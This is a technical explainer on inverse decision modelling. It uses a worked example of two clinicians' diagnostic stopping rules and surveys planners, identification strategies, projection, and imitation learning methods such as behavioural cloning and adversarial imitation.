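# Inverse decision modelling: recovering how an agent decides from what it does

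## What does inverse decision modelling try to find out?

Inverse decision modelling describes how an agent makes decisions, based on a record of what the agent saw and did. An investigator chooses a family of planning procedures and looks for the one whose behaviour comes closest to the record. The settings of that procedure serve as the description. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) gave the method its general form in *Inverse Decision Modeling*. Their examples are medical, and they focus on people who decide reasonably well but not perfectly.

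Suppose two clinicians, Ames and Bell, see patients who may have some disease. Each can order as many tests as she likes before making a diagnosis, but both declare the patient ill after two positive results in a row, when a third test would have been worthwhile. Ames does this because she thinks the tests are right eight times in ten when they are right seven times in ten, so two positives seem nearly conclusive to her. Bell knows how accurate the tests are, but she fears a wrong diagnosis less than she should. Anyone reading their charts would see the same habit in both.

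The difference between Ames and Bell hardly matters for predicting what either will do with the next patient, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants them to do better. If Ames is shown the true error rate, she will start ordering the third test. Bell already knows the rate, but she might change if she heard what became of the patients she got wrong. If the hospital bought a new test and told everyone its accuracy, only Bell's fault would remain. Jarrett and colleagues simulated a similar pair. One of their agents overreacts to evidence, while the other weighs it correctly but has too low a threshold for stopping. Both tend to settle on a diagnosis after two positive tests, where an unbiased agent waits for three.

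### Decisions made in sequence

Both clinicians face what mathematicians call a decision process, a model of choices that come one after another and affect what comes next. At every step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, include two more ingredients in the definition. A reward is a number for each combination of state and action, and it stands for whatever the investigator takes the agent to be pursuing (economists often say "utility"). A discount factor, written $\gamma$ and lying between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 10 is worth 9.5 if it comes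 one step later and about 9 if it comes two steps later. Adding up the discounted rewards gives the return:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. (In economics, as Rawat and Rust warn, the word usually means a tax or a regulation.) An optimal policy earns the highest expected return, and the value of a situation is the expected return from that point on under such a policy. In Bellman's equation, the value of a situation equals the immediate reward of the best available action plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next situation. Because the same relation holds for every situation, one can often solve a long chain of decisions as a small set of simultaneous equations.

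Diagnosis is further complicated because the clinician cannot see the state, which is whether the patient is ill. A test result is only a noisy sign of it. She has to act on a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the possible states. With only two states, the belief is a single number, the probability that the patient is ill. Jarrett and colleagues therefore divide the agent into two policies. A recognition policy turns observations into beliefs, possibly with some bias, and a decision policy turns beliefs into actions. Ames goes wrong in recognition, because her belief after two positive tests is too high. Bell's beliefs are correct, but she goes wrong in how she acts on them.

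### A diagnosis task and its ideal solution

In the 2021 paper's simulated task, patients are ill or healthy with equal probability. A test gives the right answer 70% of the time, for ill and healthy patients alike. Each test subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, a correct diagnosis adds 10, and a wrong one subtracts 36. The discount factor is 0.95. Jarrett and colleagues leave their agent unsure how accurate the test is. If the agent knows the 70% figure, the problem can be solved by hand.

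An ill patient is $0.7/0.3 = 7/3$ times as likely as a healthy one to test positive, so by Bayes' rule every positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 7/3 and every negative result divides them by 7/3. A positive and a negative therefore cancel, and the belief depends only on the lead, the number of positives minus the number of negatives. A lead of one gives odds of 7 to 3, or a belief of 0.70 that the patient is ill. A lead of two gives 49 to 9, or 0.845, and a lead of three gives 343 to 27, or 0.927. A negative lead of the same size gives the same belief that the patient is healthy.

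Next comes the worth of stopping. If the agent holds the likelier condition with probability $b$ and diagnoses it on the spot, the expected reward is

$$10b - 36(1-b) = 46b - 36,$$

which is positive only when $b$ exceeds about 0.78. At a lead of one a diagnosis loses 3.8 on average. At a lead of two it gains 2.86, and it is easy to see why a clinician might be content with that.

The ideal agent compares the 2.86 with what another test would bring. At a lead of two the next result is positive with probability $0.7 \times 0.845 + 0.3 \times 0.155$, or 0.638. That takes the lead to three, where stopping is worth 6.64. Otherwise the lead drops back to one, and the agent has to carry on from there. Writing $V_0$, $V_1$ and $V_2$ for the values of being at a lead of zero, one and two, and supposing for the moment that the agent tests at all three, Bellman's equation gives

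$$V_0 = -1 + 0.95\,V_1$$

$$V_1 = -1 + 0.95\,(0.58\,V_2 + 0.42\,V_0)$$

$$V_2 = -1 + 0.95\,(0.638 \times 6.64 + 0.362\,V_1)$$

The solution is $V_0 = -0.41$, $V_1 = 0.62$ and $V_2 = 3.24$. Since 3.24 is more than 2.86, testing again is the better choice at a lead of two. At a lead of three, testing again is the worse choice.

| Lead | Belief in the likelier condition | Value of diagnosing now | Value of testing again |
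|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −13.00 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −3.80 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 2.86 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 6.64 | 5.43 |

So the ideal agent keeps testing until one answer is three ahead, then stops. Always stopping at a lead of two lowers the expected return at the outset only slightly, from −0.41 to −0.73, or about a third of the price of one test. The clinical difference is much larger. An agent who stops at two orders an average of 3.4 tests per patient and gets about 16 diagnoses in 100 wrong, while one who stops at three orders 6.4 tests and gets about 7 wrong. An investigator who looked only at returns could easily miss the problem.

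The same equations show why Ames and Bell each stop after two positive tests. If Ames believes the test is 80% accurate instead of 70%, two positive results give her a belief of 0.94, already higher than the ideal agent reaches with three. Diagnosing then seems to her to be worth 7.29 and testing again 6.82, so she stops. If Bell has the accuracy right but sets the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 26 instead of 36, stopping at two is worth 4.41 to her and another test 4.04, so she stops too. Each is making the best choice given her own beliefs and penalties. On this task they would also order the same tests and give the same diagnoses for every patient with the same results, so the investigator cannot tell them apart from the record alone and needs outside information, such as an agreed figure for the harm of a wrong diagnosis.

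### The ideal, the actual and the correction

Decision analysts distinguish three kinds of work, and Jarrett and colleagues build on the distinction. Normative analysis works out what ideal behaviour would be. It usually relies on expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s and which optimal control extends to sequences of decisions. The calculation of the three-test lead is a small example. Descriptive analysis describes what people actually do, measured against that ideal. Prescriptive analysis looks for ways to bring their behaviour closer to the ideal, for example through medical guidelines or aids that nudge a decision-maker at the right moment. Inverse decision modelling is descriptive, but it needs a normative standard to start from.

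Jarrett and colleagues hold that the descriptive step has to come before the prescriptive one, since nobody can correct an imperfection without knowing what it is. That is a little too strong as a general rule. A hospital could order every clinician to wait for a lead of three, and if Ames and Bell obeyed, their charts would improve even if nobody had found out what was wrong with either. But the order would be good only for this test at its current accuracy and cost. If either changed, the hospital would have to work out a new rule, and Ames and Bell, left to their own judgement, would go wrong again for the same reasons as before. A remedy aimed at the cause would last longer, but a hospital that doesn't know the cause may choose the wrong remedy, such as a statistics course for Bell.

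Describing real decisions also requires more than the normative theory provides. An ideal agent generally makes the same choice whenever it faces the same situation. But Rawat and Rust point out that different individuals in the same observed state typically make different choices, which a model of a single optimal rule cannot explain. Economists usually explain this variation by assuming that each person sees something the investigator does not. Jarrett and colleagues instead assume that the agent has a limited capacity for processing information and may have a distorted picture of the world, and they want to measure both the limit and the distortion.

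To answer their leading question, the investigator therefore first states what the agent ought to be pursuing, then asks how, and by how much, its behaviour falls short of pursuing it well. In medicine the first step is often feasible, because someone can roughly estimate the average harms and benefits of wrong and right diagnoses. But these estimates are the investigator's assumptions, and Bell is too careless only if 36 is the right penalty. If mistakes in her clinic do less harm, perhaps because a colleague re-examines every patient within the week, 26 may be the better figure. She would then be an ideal decision-maker whom the investigator has measured against the wrong standard, and no amount of data on her diagnoses could show which penalty is right.

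Jarrett and colleagues claim only that a clinician behaves as if a fitted setting corresponded to some process in her head, not that it does.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were working on inverse decision problems long before 2021. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control theory, which is to find every performance criterion for which a given control law (a rule for steering a machine according to its present state) is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in a NASA report called *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, applied the idea to mathematical models of human operators. Their data were inconclusive, but they recognised a difficulty that remains today, that any control system can be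 made to come out as optimal if one is free to choose the loss function. Economists took up a similar problem. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled how Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. Rust also tested whether Zurcher was myopic, that is, whether he ignored the future consequences of his choices, and *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* later replicated those tests. In computer science, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Rawat and Rust show that the economists and the computer scientists arrived at similar equations despite their independent origins. In cognitive science, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*,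 proposed that people make sense of one another by inverting a model of a roughly rational agent. They developed this proposal, which they called inverse planning, in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Jarrett and colleagues then brought most of the machine-learning methods under one definition. They observed that, with very few exceptions, this work had assumed an ideal or nearly ideal agent and inferred only its reward. Their own worked example instead holds the reward fixed and estimates the agent's limitations.

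## How is an inverse decision model built from observed behaviour?

Jarrett and colleagues set out the method in five definitions, which lead from a record of an agent's behaviour to a model of how it decides.

### Behaviour

A trajectory records what the agent observed and did at each step of one run of decisions, $h = (x_0, u_0, x_1, u_1, \dots)$, where $x$ is an observation and $u$ is an action. Definition 1 defines a behaviour $\phi$ as a probability distribution over trajectories. For example, one patient's chart is a single draw from a clinician's behaviour, and a few thousand charts let an investigator estimate the distribution. The distribution does not include beliefs, rewards or the patient's true condition, because the charts do not record them.

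The agent's two policies and the environment together produce this distribution. At any moment the agent is in an internal state $z$, which in the diagnosis task is its belief. The decision policy $\pi(u \mid z)$ gives the probability of each action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a new observation $x'$. The environment determines the probabilities of both, and the agent may misjudge them. The recognition policy $\rho(z' \mid z, u, x')$ turns the old internal state, the action and the observation into a new internal state $z'$, and the cycle repeats. Jarrett and colleagues write $\phi_{\pi,\rho}$ for the resulting behaviour.

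For example, a chart might read "test, positive, test, positive, diagnose ill". Two tests in a row come out positive for 49% of ill patients and 9% of healthy ones, or 29% of patients overall. Ames and Bell both diagnose illness at that point, so the chart has probability 0.29 under either clinician's behaviour. It has probability 0 under the ideal agent's behaviour, because the ideal agent orders a third test. Ames's and Bell's charts never differ, so the two clinicians have the same behaviour by Definition 1.

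If the agent's internal state follows from its history without any further randomness, the probability of a trajectory splits into two products:

$$\phi_{\pi,\rho}(h) = \prod_t \pi(u_t \mid z_t) \;\times\; \prod_t P(x_t \mid x_0, u_0, \dots, x_{t-1}, u_{t-1})$$

The product on the right depends only on the environment, so it is the same for any agent who sees the same patients. To judge which of two agents more likely made the decisions in a chart, an investigator needs only the product of the action probabilities on the left.

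### Planners

Definition 2 introduces the planner, a mapping

$$F : \Psi \times \Theta \to \Phi$$

from a problem setting $\psi$ and a planning parameter $\theta$ to a behaviour. The problem setting covers the possible states, observations and actions. The planning parameter holds whatever is peculiar to the agent, such as its reward, its discount factor or its idea of how accurate the test is. To run a planner for Ames, an investigator would solve Bellman's equation with an accuracy of 80%, then follow the resulting rule through a world in which the test is right only 70% of the time.

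Planners often work by optimisation. Jarrett and colleagues write this case as

$$F(\psi, \theta) = \phi_{\pi^*,\rho^*}, \qquad (\pi^*, \rho^*) = \arg\max_{\pi,\rho}\; \mathcal{F}_\psi(\pi, \rho; \theta)$$

where $\mathcal{F}_\psi$ might be the expected return. Under most such objectives the best recognition policy is perfect Bayesian inference, or plain copying if the agent can see the state, so a theory of ideal agents can leave recognition out. With $\rho$ in the definition, the theory has room for an agent like Ames.

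The definition also requires the optimisation to have exactly one solution. If two actions are equally good, a planner that picks "the best action" has two solutions, and $F$ does not return a definite behaviour. Jarrett and colleagues avoid this with Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action rises smoothly with its value, so equally good actions are equally likely. Internal states raise a similar problem, because one could relabel them and adjust both policies without changing any action. The solution is to define an internal state as a belief about the state of the world and to allow only Bayesian updates of it, with or without bias.

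Many kinds of planner fit the definition. The simplest is a decision rule, whose parameters are the rule itself, for instance the weights of a neural network that maps histories to actions. It has no objective, and running $F$ just means applying the rule. A model-based planner computes the best policy from a reward and a model of how the world responds, as in the diagnosis task. A model-free learner has a reward but no such model, and finds its policy by trial and error. Both have one version for states the agent can see and another for hidden states. Some planners also add a bonus for randomness to the return, or subtract a penalty for departing from a habitual policy. The bounded-rationality planner in the 2021 paper includes penalties of this kind.

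*Quantitative Epistemology*, a set of lecture slides by van der Schaar (2021), sorts six of her group's methods by the question each is meant to answer. The table separates what the investigator fixes from what must be inferred from the data.

| Question | Planner | Fixed by the investigator | Estimated from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| How timely are the agent's decisions? | Gathers information before a deadline | Deadline and cost of information | Importance of accuracy, speed and efficiency |
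| What reward does the agent pursue? | Reinforcement learning, which seeks a high return | Nothing | Reward |
| How much do the outcomes of other possible actions count? | Reinforcement learning over such outcomes | The outcomes | Weight of each |
| What does the agent believe? | Acts according to which region its belief falls in | The set of states | How beliefs change, and the boundaries of the regions |
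| How well does the agent pursue an ideal reward? | Bounded rationality | Reward | Flexibility, optimism and adaptivity |
| How does behaviour change over time? | Strategies for repeated one-step choices | Nothing | Beliefs about the reward, at each time |

The entry "Nothing" in the row on reward is generous. Jarrett and colleagues note that an investigator who chooses the usual planner for inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from behaviour) has already assumed that the agent sees every state, knows how the world works and optimises without error.

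### Running the planner backwards

Definition 3 divides the parameters in two, $\Theta = \Theta_{\text{norm}} \times \Theta_{\text{desc}}$. The investigator fixes the normative parameters $\theta_{\text{norm}}$ as the standard of comparison and estimates the descriptive parameters $\theta_{\text{desc}}$. An inverse planner is a mapping

$$G : \Phi \times \Theta_{\text{norm}} \to \Theta_{\text{desc}}$$

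from the demonstrator's behaviour and the normative parameters to the descriptive ones. Usually it takes the form of a search for the smallest mismatch:

$$G(\phi_{\text{demo}}, \theta_{\text{norm}}) = \arg\min_{\theta_{\text{desc}}}\; \mathcal{G}_\psi(\phi_{\text{demo}}, \phi_{\text{imit}}), \qquad \phi_{\text{imit}} = F(\psi, (\theta_{\text{norm}}, \theta_{\text{desc}}))$$

In practice the investigator picks a value for the descriptive parameters, runs the planner, compares the imitated behaviour $\phi_{\text{imit}}$ with the demonstrator's, and repeats this with a new value. Each attempt requires solving the planning problem again, which is one reason to keep the problem small. Jarrett and colleagues observe that medical models of dementia, cancer screening and lung disease often have only two to four states.

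Some normative parameters are unavoidable, because an investigator can learn nothing useful from behaviour alone about an agent whose goal and way of planning are both unknown. The choice of which parameters to fix also affects what kind of description the model gives. In the diagnosis task, suppose the investigator fixes the reward at its agreed values and leaves free the accuracy that the clinician believes the test has. Solving Bellman's equation for each accuracy shows that stopping at a lead of two is the best rule for anyone who believes the accuracy is between about 74.4% and 96.1%. Ames, who believes it is 80%, falls inside that range. The model also describes Bell, but incorrectly, as someone who overrates the test.

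If the investigator instead fixes the accuracy at 70% and leaves the penalty for a wrong diagnosis free, any penalty between about 10.8 and 31.9 leads to the same rule. Both models reproduce every chart, but this one is right about Bell, whose penalty is 26, and wrong about Ames.

The ranges are wide because an exact optimiser changes its behaviour in jumps. The best rule stays the same as the believed accuracy rises from 75% to 95%, so every value in that range gives a mismatch of zero and the search cannot narrow it further. Under a Boltzmann planner, even a small change in belief shifts the action probabilities slightly, so a large enough record would narrow the range.

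### What the search can minimise

Jarrett and colleagues sort earlier methods by identification strategy, meaning the quantity the search minimises and the kind of record it requires. Seven of these strategies follow.

| Strategy | Record | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum perturbation | Optimal choices without randomness | Distance of the parameters from a default, among those that reproduce the behaviour exactly |
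| Maximum margin | Optimal choices without randomness | Value of the imitation minus value of the demonstrator's behaviour, both under the candidate parameters |
| Multiple experimentation | Optimal choices in several environments | The most that the demonstrator could have gained by a different action |
| Distance minimisation | Trajectories with a score for each | Gap between the score and the total reward under the candidate parameters |
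| Preference extrapolation | Pairs of trajectories, with the better one marked | Improbability of the rankings |
| Soft policy matching | Optimal choices with some randomness | Divergence between the probabilities of actions, given the observations so far |
| Distribution matching | Optimal choices with some randomness | Divergence between the distributions of whole trajectories |

Minimum perturbation would estimate Ames's belief by choosing the value closest to a default that still explains her charts. With the true accuracy of 70% as the default, the estimate is about 74.4%. Her actual error is more than twice as large as this implies. Mismatch alone gives a range of possible beliefs, and minimum perturbation narrows it to a single value only by assuming a default.

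Maximum margin has a well-known weakness when it is used to infer the reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, every behaviour has the same value, so the difference in value is zero and the fit is perfect but explains nothing about the behaviour. One variant therefore adds a regulariser, a term that penalises some parameter values regardless of the data.

Soft policy matching uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution $q$ is from another distribution $p$:

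$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. When $p$ is the demonstrator's distribution, minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Since the environment's part of a trajectory's probability cancels in the ratio $p/q$, soft policy matching and distribution matching coincide for this divergence, but they can differ when distribution matching uses another one.

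### When the result is a projection

The last two definitions join the pieces. Definition 4 applies $G$ to the demonstrator's behaviour and then runs the planner on the result, with the normative parameters held fixed throughout:

$$\text{proj} = F_{\theta_{\text{norm}}} \circ G_{\theta_{\text{norm}}}$$

Jarrett and colleagues call this a projection onto $\Phi_{\theta_{\text{norm}}}$, the family of behaviours the planner can produce as the descriptive parameters vary. By Definition 5, the inverse decision model of the demonstrator is the projected behaviour, $\phi^*_{\text{imit}} = \text{proj}(\phi_{\text{demo}})$. An investigator can read off the model's parameters and, because it is generative, also run it on new patients.

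In mathematics, a projection must be idempotent, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. For example, dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane gives a point already in the plane, so projecting again leaves it unchanged. Definition 4 does not guarantee idempotence, because Definition 3 places so few constraints on $G$.

Idempotence does hold if $\mathcal{G}_\psi$ is a mismatch that is never negative and is zero only for identical behaviours. Suppose the first application of $G$ returns parameters $\theta_1$, which the planner turns into a behaviour $\phi_1$. If $\phi_1$ is then treated as the demonstrator's behaviour, the search can reach the minimum mismatch of zero by choosing $\theta_1$ again. Any parameters it chooses must therefore have zero mismatch, so the planner turns them into $\phi_1$ too. In the diagnosis task, the search could return 80%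 the first time and 90% the second, but the behaviour would be the same. The same argument shows that projection does not change the behaviour of a demonstrator who already belongs to the family.

A regulariser can break this. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces one choice between a better and a worse action, and the planner's noise parameter can set the probability of the better action anywhere from 50% to 100%. The demonstrator picks the better action 90% of the time and so belongs to the family. Let $G$ minimise the divergence of the imitation from the demonstrator plus, with equal weight, its divergence from a fair coin. The minimum lies halfway between 90% and 50%, at 70%. Applying the same procedure to the agent who picks the better action 70% of the time gives 60%, and the next round gives 55%, so each pass makes the agent look more careless.

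A Bayesian prior has the same effect, but the effect weakens as data accumulate. The fair-coin term is equivalent to a prior of ten imaginary choices, split evenly, added to ten real ones. With ten thousand real choices at 90%, the same prior would move the estimate only to about 89.96%. The effect of a regulariser does not weaken in this way if its weight stays in proportion to the data. In an appendix, Jarrett and colleagues also use the word "projection" for fits whose objective contains a regulariser and an entropy term, which favours randomness. These fits generally fail the test, because the search allows some mismatch to make the imitation more random, and does so again on the next pass.

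An investigator can check for this by simulating charts from the fitted model and refitting the model to them. If the simulated behaviour drifts steadily in one direction, some of what seemed to be a fact about the clinician came from $G$. Passing this check does not show that a description is good, because an inverse planner that ignored the charts and returned the same parameters for everyone would always pass.

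### A demonstrator outside the family

Everything changes a little when no setting of the planner reproduces the demonstrator. Suppose an agent meets two situations equally often. In each there is a better and a worse action, and their values differ by 1. The demonstrator picks the better action 90% of the time in one situation and 60% of the time in the other. The investigator's planner is a Boltzmann rule with a single noise parameter $\alpha$:

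$$P(\text{better action}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\alpha}}$$

Because the value gap is 1 in both situations, this planner picks the better action equally often in both. No value of $\alpha$ gives 90% in one and 60% in the other, so the search settles on a value that gives a rate between the two.

If $G$ minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\phi_{\text{demo}} \| \phi_{\text{imit}})$, which is maximum likelihood, the compromise is the average of the two rates, 75%. If $G$ minimises the reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\phi_{\text{imit}} \| \phi_{\text{demo}})$, the compromise is found by averaging the log-odds instead. The demonstrator's odds of choosing well are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the compromise is their geometric mean, $\sqrt{9 \times 1.5} = 3.67$ to 1, or a rate of 78.6%. This rate is higher because the reverse divergence heavily penalises the imitation for doing what the demonstrator rarely does,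 and in one of the situations the demonstrator rarely picks the worse action.

Other divergences give different answers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and measures how far both distributions are from their midpoint. In this example, total variation is the difference between two probabilities.

| Quantity to minimise | Rate of better choices in both situations | Noise parameter $\alpha$ |
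|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler, demonstrator first | 75.0% | 0.91 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 76.7% | 0.84 |
| Kullback–Leibler, imitation first | 78.6% | 0.77 |
| Total variation | Anything from 60% to 90% | 0.46 to 2.47 |

Total variation does not give a single best rate, because moving the rate towards 90% worsens the fit in one situation by exactly as much as it improves it in the other. All four criteria would agree if the demonstrator had picked the better action 75% of the time in both situations. The choice of criterion matters here because no model in the family matches the demonstrator, and it would still matter with unlimited data. Two investigators using the same charts and planner could publish noise parameters of 0.91 and 0.77 for the same clinician without either making a mistake.

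The mix of cases also affects the result. If the situation that the demonstrator handles well came up three times as often as the other, maximum likelihood would estimate 82.5%. The agent would look more reliable even though it behaved the same way in each situation as before.

Anyone who implements the method should also know about a slip in the 2021 paper. Equation 24, the criterion for fitting the bounded-rationality planner, as printed asks for the parameters that minimise the expected log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. It should ask for the maximum. Jarrett and colleagues derive the equation from the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the demonstrator first, which expands to

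$$D_{\text{KL}}(\phi_{\text{demo}} \| \phi_{\text{imit}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log \phi_{\text{demo}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log \phi_{\text{imit}}]$$

The imitation appears only in the term with the minus sign, so the divergence is smallest when the log-likelihood is largest. In the two-situation example, following the printed version literally would push the rate of better choices towards 100% and describe an agent who errs one time in four as faultless. The paper's summary of preference extrapolation has the same sign error. The error may come from mixing conventions, since van der Schaar writes the matching criterion in her slides as the negative of the divergence, which one would maximise.

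### What the projection leaves out

At 75% in both situations, the model is a fair summary of the demonstrator's overall error rate, but it doesn't show where the errors occur. The demonstrator chooses well 90% of the time in one situation and 60% in the other. An agent with these two rates swapped would have the same maximum-likelihood model, as would an agent who was perfect in one situation and tossed a coin in the other. Someone trying to help the demonstrator would want to know that most of its mistakes occur in one situation, and the projection discards that information. Jarrett and colleagues concede in an appendix that a projection may lose too much information.

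The investigator can at least measure the loss, because the mismatch does not fall to zero. In the two-situation example, it is about 0.063 per choice at the maximum-likelihood setting, in natural-logarithm units, so a record of 100 choices would typically be more than 500 times as probable under the demonstrator's true rates as under 75% throughout. Readers can't detect this from a published value of $\alpha$ unless the mismatch is reported with it.

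Adding a second noise parameter, so that each situation has its own, would bring the mismatch to zero here. With many situations, the investigator could keep adding parameters until the planner reproduced any behaviour, but the description would then be a table of how often the agent did each thing, which is roughly what the charts already contained.

In *Behavior Learning (BL)*, Ma, Liang and Li (2026) describe a family of models that can grow along this scale. Their method covers single choices instead of sequences, and they don't use the terms "planner" and "projection", but it has equivalent parts. The planner is a Boltzmann rule over a reward made up of blocks. Each block stands for one optimisation problem, with a term for what the agent wants and penalties for breaking its constraints. For choices among distinct options, the inverse planner minimises cross-entropy, which is again maximum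 likelihood. For continuous quantities, it uses denoising score matching, which fits the slope of the log-probability instead of the probability itself. Ma and colleagues prove that with enough blocks the family can come arbitrarily close, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to any continuous and everywhere positive distribution of responses, so a large enough model would lose almost nothing in projection. They still rate the single-block version as the easiest to interpret, because it can be written out as one optimisation problem, whereas a reader of the deep versions has to work upwards layer by layer.

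## How do the aims of imitation and apprenticeship learning differ?

Imitation learning looks for a policy that reproduces the demonstrator's actions, so a planner flexible enough to reproduce any behaviour suits it, even though such a planner makes a poor description. Apprenticeship learning looks for a policy that earns at least the demonstrator's return under an unspecified reward. Researchers don't use the two names consistently. Rawat and Rust list apprenticeship learning as another name for imitation learning, while Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define imitation learning by performance on an unobserved reward, which is what Jarrett and colleagues call apprenticeship learning. The two aims can lead to different policies, because a policy can match the demonstrator's return without acting like the demonstrator at all, and a near-perfect copy can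 earn much less than the original.

### Copying actions

The simplest method of imitation is behavioural cloning, which treats the record as a prediction problem: given everything up to some moment, guess the next action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other physical systems, gives the usual loss, which in this notation is

$$L(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi(u \mid h)]$$

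where $u$ is a recorded action, $h$ is the history before it, and the average runs over the record. A clone that gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11 on it, and one that gave it 0.1 scores 2.3. Behavioural cloning thus pairs a bare decision rule with soft policy matching, and Jarrett and colleagues suggest this pairing for anyone whose only aim is to replicate actions.

A low loss does not guarantee good results when someone runs the clone. The record contains only situations the demonstrator encountered, and one mistake can take the clone outside them, where its next action is little better than a guess. Suppose a driver never leaves the road and receives a reward of 1 for every step on it. The clone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the road at each step, and once off it never returns. On average, it collects 0.5 less reward than the driver on a trip of 100 steps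 and 48 less on a trip of 1,000 steps. The trip is ten times as long, but the shortfall is almost a hundred times as large. If the clone could return to the road after a single step, the average shortfalls would be only 0.01 and 0.1.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out the general form of this effect in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If a clone errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the demonstrator encounters, its loss over $H$ steps can be of order $\varepsilon H^2$. Foster and colleagues note that the loss can be this large even in a problem with three states. One remedy is to let the clone act, ask the demonstrator what it would have done in each situation the clone reached, and add the answers to the data. The loss then grows only in proportion to $H$, provided that a single wrong action never adds much loss once the demonstrator takes over. But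 this remedy requires a demonstrator who can answer, so it can't be used when the only data are old records, such as ten years of hospital charts.

Since 2024 the theory has become more favourable to plain cloning in some settings and less so in others. Foster and colleagues consider $n$ recorded trajectories, a finite class $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's, and a total reward that varies by at most $R$. If the demonstrator never randomises and uses one rule at every step, a clone fitted with the logarithmic loss above loses at most about

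$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

which does not depend on $H$. With rewards of up to 1 per step, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss is linear in the length of the trip, where the older analysis gave a square.

This is consistent with the driving example, which held the error rate fixed. When one rule covers every step, recordings of longer trips give the clone more steps to learn from. If ten times as many steps cut its error rate to one in 100,000, the loss on the 1,000-step trip would be about 5 instead of 48. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The gap between clone and demonstrator did not widen as the tasks grew longer, and in the game it narrowed slightly. They also proved that, under their assumptions, questioning the demonstrator does not improve the result further in general. However, the dependence on the square of the task's length returns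 if the demonstrator may use a different rule at each step, and in the worst case also if it randomises.

Imitation can go much more wrong when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some seemingly benign problems the clone's loss exceeds its error on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with $H$. For example, suppose a tightrope walker's distance from the rope increases by half at every step unless she corrects it. If the record shows only perfect steps, a clone never learns the correction, and an error of one millimetre becomes more than three metres after 20 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes the proof to mean that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent such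 growth. It therefore studies other remedies, including policies that commit to several actions at a time and data that stray from the demonstrator's usual path. These are worst cases, and the errors of the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiment did not explode, although its actions were also continuous.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues that when the demonstrator's answers are noisy, training on situations that the learner itself reaches is the better method. The paper's main guarantee still contains a factor of $H$. A different procedure removes this factor under an additional condition, but the data it needs grow in proportion to the number of candidate policies instead of the logarithm of that number.

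Compounding errors matter less to someone studying clinicians than to someone building a robot. A cloned policy's errors compound only when it acts. An investigator who uses it to predict the next decision in a real chart starts each time from a situation the clinician reached. The charts may also be short. In the dementia data that Jarrett and colleagues used, the median patient had three consecutive visits.

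### Copying where the actions lead

Distribution matching compares how often two agents find themselves in each situation, as well as what they do there. Most of these methods use the occupancy measure, which for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\rho_\pi(s,u) = \pi(u \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

or in words, the discounted number of times the agent can expect to be in state $s$ and take action $u$. The expected return is then a simple sum, $\sum_{s,u} \rho_\pi(s,u)\, r(s,u)$, which one can write as $r \cdot \rho_\pi$. When the agent sees the state, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a policy with the demonstrator's occupancy measure acts exactly as the demonstrator does.

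If a clone leaves the road, a method that compares occupancies penalises it for every step it spends in the ditch, where the demonstrator never goes. Such a method requires running the policy, in the world or in a simulator, to find out where it goes.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) point out that exact matching is also a bad idea with a finite record. In a large environment most combinations of state and action never appear in the data, and an exact match would forbid the policy from ever visiting them. They relax the match with the help of a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell the demonstrator's state–action pairs from the policy's. The policy earns reward for fooling it. The best possible discriminator assigns each pair the probability

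$$D(s,u) = \frac{\rho_{\text{demo}}(s,u)}{\rho_{\text{demo}}(s,u) + \rho_\pi(s,u)}$$

of having come from the demonstrator, and this is one half everywhere once the two occupancy measures agree. Training the two networks against each other amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures, with a bonus for randomness.

### Matching returns

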